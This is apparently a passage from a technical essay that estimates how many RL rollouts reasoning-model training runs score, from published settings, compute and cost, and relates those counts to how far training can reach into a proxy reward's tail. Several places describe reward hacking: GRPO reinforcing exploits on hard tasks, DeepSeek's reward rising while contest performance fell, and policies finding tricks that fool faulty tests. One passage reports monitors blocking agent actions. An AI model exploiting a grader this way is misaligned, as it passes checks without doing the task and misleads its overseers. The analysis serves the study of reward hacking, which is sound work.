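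Several research groups have published the settings of their reasoning training runs, so the count is often a product of three numbers. Most mistakes come from misreading the word "step" or from overlooking completions that the grader scored but the trainer never used.

### Group-based policy optimization

R1-Zero used GRPO rather than PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO doesn't need this network because it uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same prompt as the expected reward. The count includes the group size because each prompt needs several attempts.

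The value of an attempt, A, is how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group average. If scores are pass or fail and a share p of the group passes, each passing attempt gets √((1 − p)/p). In a group of 16, a single pass gets +3.9, while each of 13 passes gets about +0.5. Training therefore reinforces an exploit much more strongly on a task where honest attempts fail than on one where they usually succeed.

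The trainer then takes the ratio of an output's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, and multiplies this ratio by A. Each update adjusts the policy to increase the product, with a cap on the ratio so that one batch can't change the policy too much. DeepSeek also subtracted a small penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much the policy's output distribution differs from a reference policy's. But it replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's change without keeping it close to the starting model.

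### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Each of R1-Zero's training steps used 32 questions with 16 outputs per question, and the run had 10,400 steps:

32 × 16 × 10,400 = 5,324,800 completions

The paper also gives a second batch size of 8,192, the number of outputs generated in each round. The trainer split these at random into 16 mini-batches of 512. A caption in the paper defines a training step as a single policy update, and each update used one mini-batch, so the run's 10,400 steps took 650 rounds of generation. Multiplying 8,192 by 10,400 would treat each step as a full round and give 85 million outputs, which is 16 times too many.

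The training time also supports the smaller count. The run took about 198 hours, which allows 18 minutes for each of 650 rounds but only 69 seconds for each of 10,400. DeepSeek limited outputs to 32,768 tokens for most of the run. Some probably reached that limit, since outputs became much longer when DeepSeek doubled it. Generating 32,768 tokens for a single answer takes about 30 tokens a second over 18 minutes, but about 480 a second over 69 seconds, which is implausible for a model of this size.

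DeepSeek also reports 1.6 epochs of training, which allows a further check. The 10,400 steps used 332,800 questions, counting repeats, so the dataset should have held about 208,000 questions, each attempted about 26 times on average.

The paper's description of its data does not match this figure. It lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, for a total of 88,000. Adding the 66,000 general prompts that DeepSeek used for R1 brings the total to only 154,000. If R1-Zero trained on the 88,000 checkable questions, it went through them 3.8 times and made about 60 attempts at each.

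The list may describe a later selection of questions than the one R1-Zero used, or the number of epochs may be wrong. The number of steps is less likely to be wrong, because 88,000 questions would last only 4,400 steps at 1.6 epochs, and the paper describes changes in the model's behaviour after step 8,000. The total of 5.3 million does not depend on the size of the dataset, so the mismatch affects only the number of attempts per question, which could be from 26 to 60. The dataset's size is also another reason to reject the figure of 85 million, which would require 3.3 million questions.

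### DeepSeek-R1

R1, the model DeepSeek built for general use, needs a separate count. It went through two stages of reinforcement learning. The second had 1,700 steps and kept most of the first stage's settings, which included 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question. That makes 870,400 completions in the second stage.

DeepSeek used general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, which produced 204,800 completions. Other developers similarly score a few hundred thousand completions in their preference stages. DeepSeek found that training longer on this reward could lead to reward hacking, and showed a case in which the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

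DeepSeek gives the batch size for the first stage but not the number of steps. It is also unclear whether that stage belongs in R1's total, because the second stage did not start from its weights. DeepSeek used the first-stage model to generate several answers to each prompt and kept about 600,000 correct reasoning answers. It then fine-tuned the original base model on these and about 200,000 other examples, and started the second stage from the fine-tuned model.

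R1's total is 870,400 if we count only the runs whose weights the released model inherited. But the 600,000 answers had also passed a check, and a model that imitates them could learn a trick that fooled the checker. A count meant to answer a question about exploits should therefore include both those answers and the rejected ones, which brings the total to 1.5 million or more. The first stage's own rollouts matter too, because they shaped the model that wrote the answers. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models on the same 800,000 examples, and those models could have learned a trick in the same way without producing any rollouts of their own.

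### ScaleRL

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared many training methods and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. Their largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 7,400 updates, using 100,000 graphics-processor (GPU) hours. Their standard batch was 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 completions per update.

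For the largest run, they raised the batch size to what they call 2,048 prompts, but they probably meant 2,048 completions. At 16 attempts per problem, that is 128 problems per update and 15.2 million completions in total. If they did mean prompts, the total would be 242 million. I think they meant completions because they elsewhere list batch sizes of 512, 768 and 2,048 together, and the 768 certainly counts completions. They also describe the larger batch as about 2.5 times the usual size.

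Computing time also points to a total of 15.2 million completions in the largest run, rather than 242 million. In most of the standard runs, the first 1,000 or so updates took about 1,500 GPU-hours, or 7 GPU-seconds per completion. The largest run produced longer answers, so it would probably have needed more time for each one. Its computing time works out to 24 GPU-seconds per completion if the total was 15.2 million, but only 1.5 if it was 242 million.

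The training set had about 52,000 problems, so 15.2 million completions is about 18 passes through the set, or 290 attempts per problem on average. The hardest problems got more, because Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem that the model had solved at least 90% of the time. They also trained a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, for 7,100 updates. That run scored 5.5 million completions if it used the standard batch, or 14.5 million if it used the larger one.

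### ProRL and BroRL

ProRL is an NVIDIA-led project that tested how much a small model improves with prolonged training. Khatri and colleagues describe the training run as about 2,000 updates with a batch size of 64. If each batch contains 64 problems with 16 attempts at each, the total is about 2 million completions.

The second version, ProRLv2, was much larger. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives its settings as 3,000 steps, 512 prompts per step and 16 attempts per prompt, which makes 24.6 million completions. A count for "ProRL" that does not specify the version could therefore be off by a factor of twelve. In this work a step is a round of generation followed by several updates, whereas DeepSeek's step is a single update.

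By the end of those 3,000 steps, the model had almost stopped improving. Liu and colleagues continued training it in two separate runs. The first kept 16 attempts per prompt, while the second, BroRL, used 512 attempts at each of 128 prompts. The average mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.02 after 10.4 million completions in the first run, and to 62.62 after 11.2 million in BroRL. After 20 million completions, BroRL reached 63.03.

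These totals are larger than the settings imply. In the run with 16 attempts per prompt, 512 prompts × 16 attempts gives 8,192 completions per step, but the reported total works out to about 19,500. They differ because the system discards every group in which all attempts pass or all fail, and generates more until the batch is full. Only 41% of completions survived this filter with 16 attempts per prompt, and 62% with 512 attempts per prompt.

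The figure of 24.6 million for ProRLv2 therefore counts only completions that the trainer used. If the trainer used 41% of completions throughout, the grader scored about 60 million. But Liu and colleagues measured that share after the model had trained for 3,000 steps, and it may have been higher earlier. Including BroRL's 20 million, the total number of completions scored in training the final model was roughly 45 to 80 million.

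### Completions that the trainer does not use

Groups with identical scores give no learning signal, and larger groups are less likely to have them. If the policy solves a problem with probability q, a group of G independent attempts has mixed results with probability

1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G

If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one correct attempt is 15% with 16 attempts and 99% with 512. BroRL's larger groups wasted less for this reason. The groups it still discarded came from problems that the model almost always or almost never solved.

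Other measurements are similar. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports the average number of usable groups per step in four training runs with eight attempts per task. Dividing these averages by the batch sizes gives usable shares of 40% and 48% for two runs on software bugs, and 48% and 52% for the other two. The paper's method, which starts some attempts from the opening part of an earlier one, raised the four shares to between 57% and 63%.

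Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, found that more than 35% of prompts gave no signal in runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. If a share w of prompts gives no signal, the system must sample 1/(1 − w) times as many prompts to fill its batches, or about 1.5 times as many at 35%. Together, these measurements suggest that the grader scores between 1.5 and 2.5 completions for each one the trainer can use.

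A published total needs multiplying by such a factor only if the system replaces the groups it discards. ProRLv2 and BroRL do this, so their stated batch sizes count only used completions, and the scored total is higher. ScaleRL drops groups without replacing them, so its stated batch size already counts every scored completion and needs no multiplier.

In *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the main runs sample 384 prompts per round for a batch of 256, with eight completions per prompt. At one round per step, 1,000 steps produce 3.1 million scored completions, of which 2.0 million are used. Each step includes four updates on 64 prompts each, so treating a step as one update, as it is for DeepSeek, would give only 512,000 used completions.

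Some methods also discard some of the attempts in groups that contain both successes and failures. Zhang and colleagues allowed 16 attempts per prompt but trained on an average of 4.6, mainly by dropping surplus failures. Counting only the attempts used for training would understate the total by a factor of up to 3.5. They also adjusted the group average so that it was never exactly 0 or 1. As a result, groups whose attempts all score the same still provide a small training signal, including groups in which every attempt uses the same exploit.

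Completions can also drop out for other reasons:

- **Length.** An answer that hits the token limit may never reach its conclusion. Khatri and colleagues found that such answers made up less than 5% of the total for most of ScaleRL's training with the standard batch. In less stable runs with that batch, a share of 10% to 15% usually preceded a lasting drop in performance.
- **Age.** When generation and training run at the same time, an answer may come from an outdated policy. Some systems could discard such answers, but Khatri and colleagues make the trainer wait if it gets eight steps ahead. New weights can arrive in the middle of an answer, so several versions of the policy may write parts of it, but it is still one rollout.
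- **Crashes.** The company Prime Intellect describes in *INTELLECT-3* (2025) how it excluded a coding attempt from training if the isolated environment for running its code failed. Such an attempt is not a candidate.

Developers also filter problems before training starts, which can take many completions. To judge difficulty, Prime Intellect had small Qwen models attempt each mathematics and coding problem 8 times and each science and logic problem 16 times. For its 70,700 problems, that comes to about 890,000 scored completions. They don't belong in INTELLECT-3's total, because a different policy generated them and Prime Intellect used them only to choose problems.

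### Disclosed runs compared

Prime Intellect also reports a small test run on 2,200 web-search questions, with 122 steps, a group size of 16 and a total batch size of 512. If that batch size counts completions, the run scored about 62,000 completions and went through the questions 1.8 times. If it counts prompts, the run went through them 28 times, which seems unlikely for a quick test of whether the environment worked.

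*MInTRL* (2026) gives a typical academic setup of 500 updates, 32 prompts per update and 16 attempts per prompt. In the paper's own method, the policy generates only eight of the 16 attempts unaided. The other eight include interventions, so they are not independent samples from the policy.

In the table below, "stated" means that the source prints the total, and "derived" means that the total comes from multiplying the settings.

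| Run | Steps | Prompts per step | Group size | Completions scored | Basis for total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 10,400 | 32 | 16 | 5.3 million | derived |
| DeepSeek-R1, second stage (2025) | 1,700 | 32 | 16 | 870,000 | derived |
| ProRL, first version (2025) | about 2,000 | 64 | 16 | about 2 million | derived, batch unit and group size assumed |
| ProRLv2 (2025) | 3,000 | 512 | 16 | 25 to 60 million | derived, discarded share uncertain |
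| ProRLv2, continued (2025) | 535 | 512 | 16 | 10.4 million | stated |
| BroRL (2025) | 191 | 128 | 512 | 20.0 million | stated |
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters (2025) | 7,400 | 128 | 16 | 15.2 million | derived, batch unit inferred |
| ScaleRL, Scout (2025) | 7,100 | 48 or 128 | 16 | 5.5 or 14.5 million | derived, batch size uncertain |
| INTELLECT-3, web-search test (2025) | 122 | 32 | 16 | 62,000 | derived, batch unit inferred |
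| *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* | 1,000 | 384 | 8 | 3.1 million | derived |
| *MInTRL* | 500 | 32 | 16 | 256,000 | derived |

The highest counts come from small models, whose completions take little compute. BroRL's model has 1.5 billion parameters, while R1-Zero has about 660 billion. So a run's count is a poor guide to how much compute it used or how capable the resulting model is.

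The number of training steps often reflects the budget rather than the point at which training stopped helping. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, first released after 750 steps. Its developers then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released Olmo 3.1. The model's score on one test of instruction following rose by 20 points, and the developers stopped because they ran out of compute while the model was still improving. If the batch size stayed the same, training the later release took about three times as many rollouts.

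### How to divide a budget of rollouts

A developer with a given rollout budget has to divide it among group size, prompts per step and number of steps. In experiments that used about 120,000 GPU-hours, Cheng and colleagues found that the best group size rises with the total budget and then levels off. Runs with small groups improved faster at first but stopped improving sooner.

They attribute the advantage of large groups partly to interference, in which learning from one problem undoes progress on another. With more attempts per problem, progress was more even across problems. The best group size levelled off at a lower value on hard problems, because large groups use many attempts on problems the model can't yet solve. It was also lower with fewer problems, levelling off at 256 attempts per problem with 500 problems and at 512 with 6,000.

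The number of prompts per step mattered less than the group size. On easy problems, varying the number of prompts changed the validation score by 1.9%, while varying the group size changed it by 9.2%. On hard problems the effects were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%. Cheng and colleagues recommend setting the group size according to the budget, using the smallest number of prompts that keeps training stable, and using the rest of the budget for more steps.

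Khatri and colleagues found that group size made little difference, but they tried only 8 to 32 attempts per prompt and kept the total batch fixed. They expect differences may become clearer with batches of more than about 2,000 completions. For an undisclosed run, 16 attempts per prompt is a reasonable first guess, since most of the runs in the table used it. A developer with a large budget would have reason to use more.

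How a run divides a given total of rollouts affects what it can find. The invented run made 16 attempts at each of 128 bugs for 1,000 steps. It could have spent the same 2,048,000 rollouts on 512 attempts at each of 32 bugs for 125 steps. That would cover at most 4,000 of its 8,000 bugs, so the policy would never encounter faulty tests in the rest. A trick with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt would appear in about 40% of the groups of 512, compared with 1.6% of the groups of 16. But the policy would have only 125 updates to build on the trick, instead of 1,000.

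## How to estimate undisclosed runs from compute, cost and tasks

The developers of the most capable models seldom publish step counts or batch sizes, so outsiders can't multiply these to count rollouts as they can for R1-Zero. But they may know roughly how much computation a model took, what its developer spends or what training tasks sell for, and they can make an estimate from any of these. The estimates below cover the reinforcement learning (RL) in the final run of one frontier model in late 2026. Each is given as a range because several inputs are guesses.

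### Computation per rollout

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it generates, one multiplication and one addition. Training on that token takes about six more: two to run it through the network again and four to work out how each weight should change. Adding these together gives

rollouts ≈ C / (8 × active parameters × tokens per rollout)

where C is the number of operations spent on RL. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for any one token, which in many large models are only a small part of the total. The token count covers the whole transcript, including the files and tool output that the model reads.

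If C = 10^26 operations, the model has 10^11 active parameters and each rollout is 100,000 tokens long, then each rollout takes 8 × 10^16 operations and the total is 1.25 billion rollouts. This is an upper limit for a model and rollouts of that size, because it assumes that all the training compute goes to RL and none to pre-training.

The formula's 8 operations per parameter per token is approximate. If the grader scores 1.5 to 2.5 rollouts for each one used in training, as in the runs with published figures, the average falls to between 4.4 and 6, and the same budget is enough to score up to 1.8 times as many rollouts. Training on each rollout twice raises the 8 to 14. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which becomes substantial in very long transcripts. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

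### How much computation goes to RL

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, cites a clarification on Twitter that this figure includes RL. Many of the models used considerably less. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". A larger compute budget would not raise the number of rollouts proportionally, because larger models also need more operations per token.

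RL's share of the total is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning training raised post-training's share. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches an older model with $200 million of pre-training, so post-training's share rises from 1% to about 9%. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of training tenfold every four months, but it expected that pace to last not much more than a year because post-training would soon make up a large part of the budget.

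Kaplan's data confirm that RL matters a great deal at the frontier, but they don't show its share. Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text before RL begins. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capabilities index, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. Pre-training can't explain much of that difference in scores. But Epoch AI's illustration suggests that a modest amount of RL can produce a large gain.

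Generation's share of cost also differs from its share of operations. Generation produces one token after another, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, and agents wait for their tools. In one experiment in *PEARL* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model fixed software bugs, and generating rollouts took 81.8% of the running time even with four times as many GPUs as training. If the two stages took turns, generation used about 95% of the active GPU time, although by the formula it does only a quarter of the operations.

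If RL performs a quarter as many operations per GPU-hour as pre-training, a developer that divides its GPU-hours equally between the two would do only 20% of its operations in RL. The estimate below uses 20% as its middle value, with a range of 10% to 50%.

### The estimate from computation

The range for active parameters runs from 10^11, an assumed round number, to 4.5 × 10^11, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models.

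The transcript lengths come from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay from Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks. The essay estimates that an average attempt took about 20,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs, and about 100,000 on frontier training tasks in August 2025. It cites Epoch AI's observation that transcripts were growing fivefold a year, and so expected the average to reach half a million tokens within a year.

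| Input | Fewest rollouts | Middle | Most rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training operations | 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| RL's share of operations | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Active parameters | 4.5 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^11 | 10^11 |
| Tokens per rollout | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Rollouts | 1.7 million | 62 million | 3.1 billion |

The outer columns show the result if all four guesses are off in the same direction, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take half the width of each range on a logarithmic scale, square them, add the squares and take the square root. That gives a factor of about 8 either way, or roughly 8 million to 500 million rollouts. Transcript length accounts for more than 60% of the sum of squares, so a reliable figure for it would narrow the estimate the most.

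Rollouts may run even longer than half a million tokens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considered tasks that take people about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 could do half the time, and guessed that o3 needed about a million output tokens for each. Training on tasks that hard would make rollouts much longer, so the same compute would produce far fewer of them. At the lower end, Alibaba's *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports RL on coding tasks with a limit of 200 turns and 128,000 tokens of context, so 100,000 tokens is a reasonable middle value for an agent's transcript.

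### A test on a disclosed run

NVIDIA published enough about Nemotron 3 Super, a 2026 model, to test the method. NVIDIA's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super* reports more than 1.2 million rollouts in 21 environment configurations. The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), gives 12 billion active parameters and 25 trillion pre-training tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took 1.8 × 10^24 operations.

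If we guessed that RL used a tenth as much computation as pre-training, with 100,000 tokens per rollout, the formula would give about 19 million rollouts, 16 times the disclosed figure. Longer rollouts can't explain the whole gap, because 1.2 million rollouts would have to average 1.6 million tokens to use that much computation, and the model's context holds only 1 million. At 100,000 tokens each, the 1.2 million rollouts would use about 0.6% as much computation as pre-training.

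NVIDIA's count of 1.2 million may leave out other stages, since its documentation page *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)* describes a primary RL stage that also has 21 environments. But a factor of 16 is a large gap for omitted stages to explain. More likely, NVIDIA devoted a much smaller share of its computation to RL than the guess assumes.

If frontier developers did the same, the middle estimate would fall from 62 million to about 2 million. Epoch AI's account of how quickly post-training grew is one reason to think their share is higher, but the possibility of a low share is the most serious doubt about the compute-based estimate.

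### What one rollout costs

Dividing an RL budget by the cost of a rollout gives an estimate of the number of rollouts without requiring the model's size. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1-Zero at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The run produced 5.3 million completions, so each cost about 4 cents. R1-Zero answered mathematics and coding questions without long exchanges with tools, so 4 cents is probably too low for an agent that works on a large program.

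Two estimates from 2025 of the cost of an agent rollout differ widely. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) guessed that each long rollout on a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1. Erdil and colleagues arrived at $7.50 by multiplying 500,000 tokens by $15 per million, the price xAI charged for Grok 4 output.

When a commenter asked about the difference, Greenblatt replied that companies also train on many smaller tasks and don't necessarily use huge numbers of reasoning tokens on most of them. He added that customers can easily pay three times what the computation costs the company.

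These two points reconcile the figures. A third of $15 is $5 per million tokens, and at that rate a 100,000-token rollout costs $0.50, well within Greenblatt's range. The $7.50 figure is 15 times higher because it assumes a rollout five times as long and includes a threefold markup. Erdil and colleagues defend the higher price by arguing that the company could have sold the same computation to customers. That is a sensible way to value a rollout, but the lower figure is better for estimating how many rollouts a given amount of hardware produced.

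R1-Zero's costs are consistent with the lower rate. Assuming its answers averaged 10,000 tokens, its training cost about $3.80 per million tokens, including weight updates. At that rate, a 100,000-token transcript would cost $0.38.

More recent prices are higher. Head Topics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*, a summary of Japanese news coverage, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the output price, 100,000 tokens sell for $4, and with Greenblatt's markup they would cost Anthropic about $1.33. The cost would be lower if much of the transcript were files the model had read, which are billed as input. About $1 per rollout is a fair middle value for late 2026.

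### The cost of a task

Erdil and colleagues then estimate the cost of training on one task. They assume 64 attempts per task, a number they attribute to DeepSeek-R1, and arrive at $480 per training run. They also assume that a developer reuses each task in five runs, which brings the total to $2,400. Barber and Denain repeat the $2,400 figure in their account of the market for training tasks.

But DeepSeek's paper gives a group size of 16. With that correction, 500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 16 attempts comes to $120, and five uses cost $600.

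The corrected $120 covers only one group, though, and a run can return to the same task several times. R1-Zero, for example, averaged 26 to 60 attempts per question over its whole run, which would cost $195 to $450 per task at $7.50 per attempt. So 64 is wrong as a group size but close to the upper estimate of R1-Zero's total attempts per question.

Erdil and colleagues use these numbers to argue that developers should pay more for good tasks, because cheap ones waste expensive computation. Their company sells such tasks, so they have a financial interest in the conclusion. Greenblatt agreed with the direction of their argument but thought they overstated spending on the average environment, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

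### The estimate from cost

The budget for RL in a final run is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, which serves here as the upper end. The lower end is an assumed $50 million and the middle is $150 million. At $1 per rollout, the middle budget pays for 150 million rollouts. Combining the budget range with costs of $0.10 to $7.50 per rollout, on a logarithmic scale as before, gives about 13 million to 1.7 billion rollouts.

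Company-wide spending is a poor substitute for this budget. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total covers much more than training one model. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. This is closer to the right category, but Epoch AI found that most such spending goes to work other than final runs. At $1 per rollout, $19 billion would give 19 billion rollouts, over a hundred times the middle estimate for a single run.

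### Tasks and attempts

Multiplying the number of tasks by the attempts at each also gives a rollout count. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that a task costs $200 to $2,000, and one said that $20,000 was possible but rare. The article also cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year.

At those interview-based prices, a developer that spent $1 billion on tasks alone would get 500,000 to 5 million of them. Greenblatt thought a leading company could afford about that much, and he considered a wider range, from 100,000 environments at $10,000 each to 10 million at $100 each. He guessed that training on each environment would take 100 to 1,000 rollouts. At that rate, training on 500,000 to 5 million tasks would take 50 million to 5 billion rollouts.

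The upper end of that range, 5 billion rollouts, is not credible for a single run. At $1 each, the rollouts would cost $5 billion, ten times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. If each used 100,000 tokens on a model with 10^11 active parameters, they would need 4 × 10^26 operations, four times the 10^26 that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under.

The calculation comes out too high partly because the money buys more than tasks for one run. Developers also pay for the simulated software in which agents work. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a replica of a website and around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. A replica can support hundreds of tasks, but a $300,000 replica with 300 tasks still adds $1,000 to the cost of each task. Exclusive rights make a purchase four to five times more expensive. Developers also use some environments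 for benchmarks or to generate examples for models to imitate, and old tasks stop being useful as models improve.

The number of attempts may also be too high. The commenter who questioned Greenblatt assumed that his figure of 100 to 1,000 attempts included about five reuses of each task, and Greenblatt did not object. If so, a single run makes only 20 to 200 attempts at each task. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, which would keep the number low on easier tasks.

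If a fifth of the $1 billion pays for tasks that end up in the final run, it buys 100,000 to 1 million of them. The middle of that range is about 316,000 tasks, which at 316 attempts each gives 100 million rollouts. If the assumed fifth could be off by a factor of three either way, the combined range is about 14 million to 700 million rollouts.

Cheap tasks could push the total higher. Mathematics problems need little more than a question and an answer, and *SWE-Universe* describes a method for producing millions of coding environments. Alibaba applied that method to its flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A developer that can generate tasks automatically is not limited by what people charge to write them, although it still has to pay for the rollouts.

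*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a small run that trained a model with 32 billion active parameters on 1,000 simulated office tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. One pass through the tasks produces 16,000 rollouts, so reaching 100 million would take 6,250 passes or a far larger set of tasks.

### Agents at work are not training rollouts

Some large numbers that developers publish look like rollout counts but measure something else. In September 2026, Anthropic reported more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic's monitors analysed over a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

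The agents' billion decisions are close in number to the ceiling from the compute formula, but this is a coincidence. The agents made these decisions while doing real work for the company, and each decision is one step in a transcript. At 30 decisions per transcript, as in the invented run, a billion decisions would come from about 33 million transcripts. A transcript is a training rollout only if Anthropic later scores it and uses the score to train a model.

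Such figures are still useful for judging how often models misbehave at work, but not how often training rewarded the misbehaviour, because a monitor that blocks an action does not adjust the model's weights.

### The range for a frontier run

The middle estimates differ by less than a factor of three:

| Starting point | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 8 million | 62 million | 500 million |
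| Cost | 13 million | 150 million | 1.7 billion |
| Tasks | 14 million | 100 million | 700 million |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimates from computation and cost both depend on transcript length, so an error in that length would move them in the same direction. If the true average is 500,000 tokens, both middle values fall by a factor of five, to about 12 million and 30 million. The estimate from tasks does not use transcript length, but it relies on an assumed share of a budget that Anthropic had only discussed.

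Together, the estimates from compute, cost and tasks support a range of about 10 million to 1 billion rollouts for the final run of a frontier model in late 2026, with 100 million as a point estimate. That is about 20 times R1-Zero's count and slightly above the highest estimate for BroRL's small model. Values near a billion require short transcripts or an unusually large budget. Values below 10 million are possible if transcripts are very long or if RL takes as small a share of computation as it apparently did for Nemotron 3 Super.

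Counting every rollout in a company's research gives a different range. Greenblatt expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL computation. If a company spent $1 billion on environments, that ratio would imply $10 billion for computation, or 10 billion rollouts at $1 each. Most of these rollouts would come from experiments and other models rather than from the run behind any one release.

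### Why the count can stall while computation grows

The number of rollouts can fall from one year to the next even when RL computation grows. Under the compute formula, the number of rollouts changes by the growth factor of RL computation divided by the growth factors of active parameters and transcript length. For example, if RL computation grows fourfold and transcripts grow fivefold while the model stays the same size, the number of rollouts falls by 20%.

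The invented run generated about 41 billion tokens in 2,048,000 rollouts of 20,000 tokens each. With four times as many tokens and rollouts of 100,000 tokens, it would generate only 1,638,400 rollouts. If compute grew fourfold and rollout length fivefold every year, then after three years compute would be 64 times as large and rollouts 125 times as long, so the number of rollouts would fall by about half.

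Both growth rates have some basis in data. You found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Erdil and colleagues took the fivefold growth in transcript length from Epoch AI. But RL compute can grow faster than total spending while its share is rising, and a dollar buys more operations as chips improve. If RL compute grew tenfold in a year and transcript length fivefold, the number of rollouts would double. During the expansion after o1, when developers might increase post-training tenfold in four months, the number of rollouts probably grew even as each became longer.

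That expansion can't continue once RL takes up a large part of the budget. After that, a developer can increase the number of rollouts only by spending more in total, making each operation cheaper or keeping transcripts short. But developers want longer tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that the future is agents that carry out whole jobs across several programs. A forecast that multiplies today's 100 million rollouts by expected growth in computation would therefore probably be too high.

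## How to turn a count into a depth in the proxy's tail

Estimating how extreme the highest-scoring of 100 million rollouts are requires an assumption about how the rollouts were drawn. The simplest is that each one is an independent draw from the starting policy. Training violates this assumption because each update changes the policy that generates the next rollouts, but the independent case has exact formulas and gives a baseline to correct.

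Suppose a share q of the starting policy's outputs score above some level. The chance that at least one of n draws does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−nq)

The best of n draws has about a 63% chance of landing in the top 1/n of the distribution, about a 10% chance of landing in the top 1/(10n), and over a 99.9% chance of landing in the top 10/n. It therefore usually lands close to the top 1/n, whatever the distribution's shape. By this measure, R1-Zero's 5.3 million completions would reach outputs that the starting policy produces about once in 5.3 million attempts.

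### Depth on a bell curve

Converting that rarity into standard deviations requires assuming a shape for the score distribution, usually the normal distribution, or bell curve. In the table below, the cut-off is the score that one draw in n exceeds. Depths are in standard deviations above the average score, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Draws (n) | Example | Cut-off for the top 1/n | Average best score | √(2 ln n) |
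|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | one group of attempts at a prompt | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 256 | all attempts at one bug in the invented run | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 256,000 | InstructGPT | 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 million | the whole invented run | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 5.3 million | R1-Zero | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 100 million | point estimate for a frontier run in late 2026 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| 500 million | high end of the estimate from computation | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
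| 1 billion | top of the range for a frontier run | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.4 |

The average best score is a little above the cut-off because the best draw sometimes beats it by a wide margin. Chen and Tyler (1999), in *Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples*, approximate the average as the point on the bell curve with a share 0.5264^(1/n) of draws below it. For large n, that is the score that one draw in about 1.56n exceeds. A blog post, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), approximates the gap between the highest and lowest of n draws, which is twice the average best score, and its formula implies one draw in 1.6n. For a spreadsheet, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* has a formula that needs no inverse normal function and covers n from 2 to 100 million:

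average best score ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4

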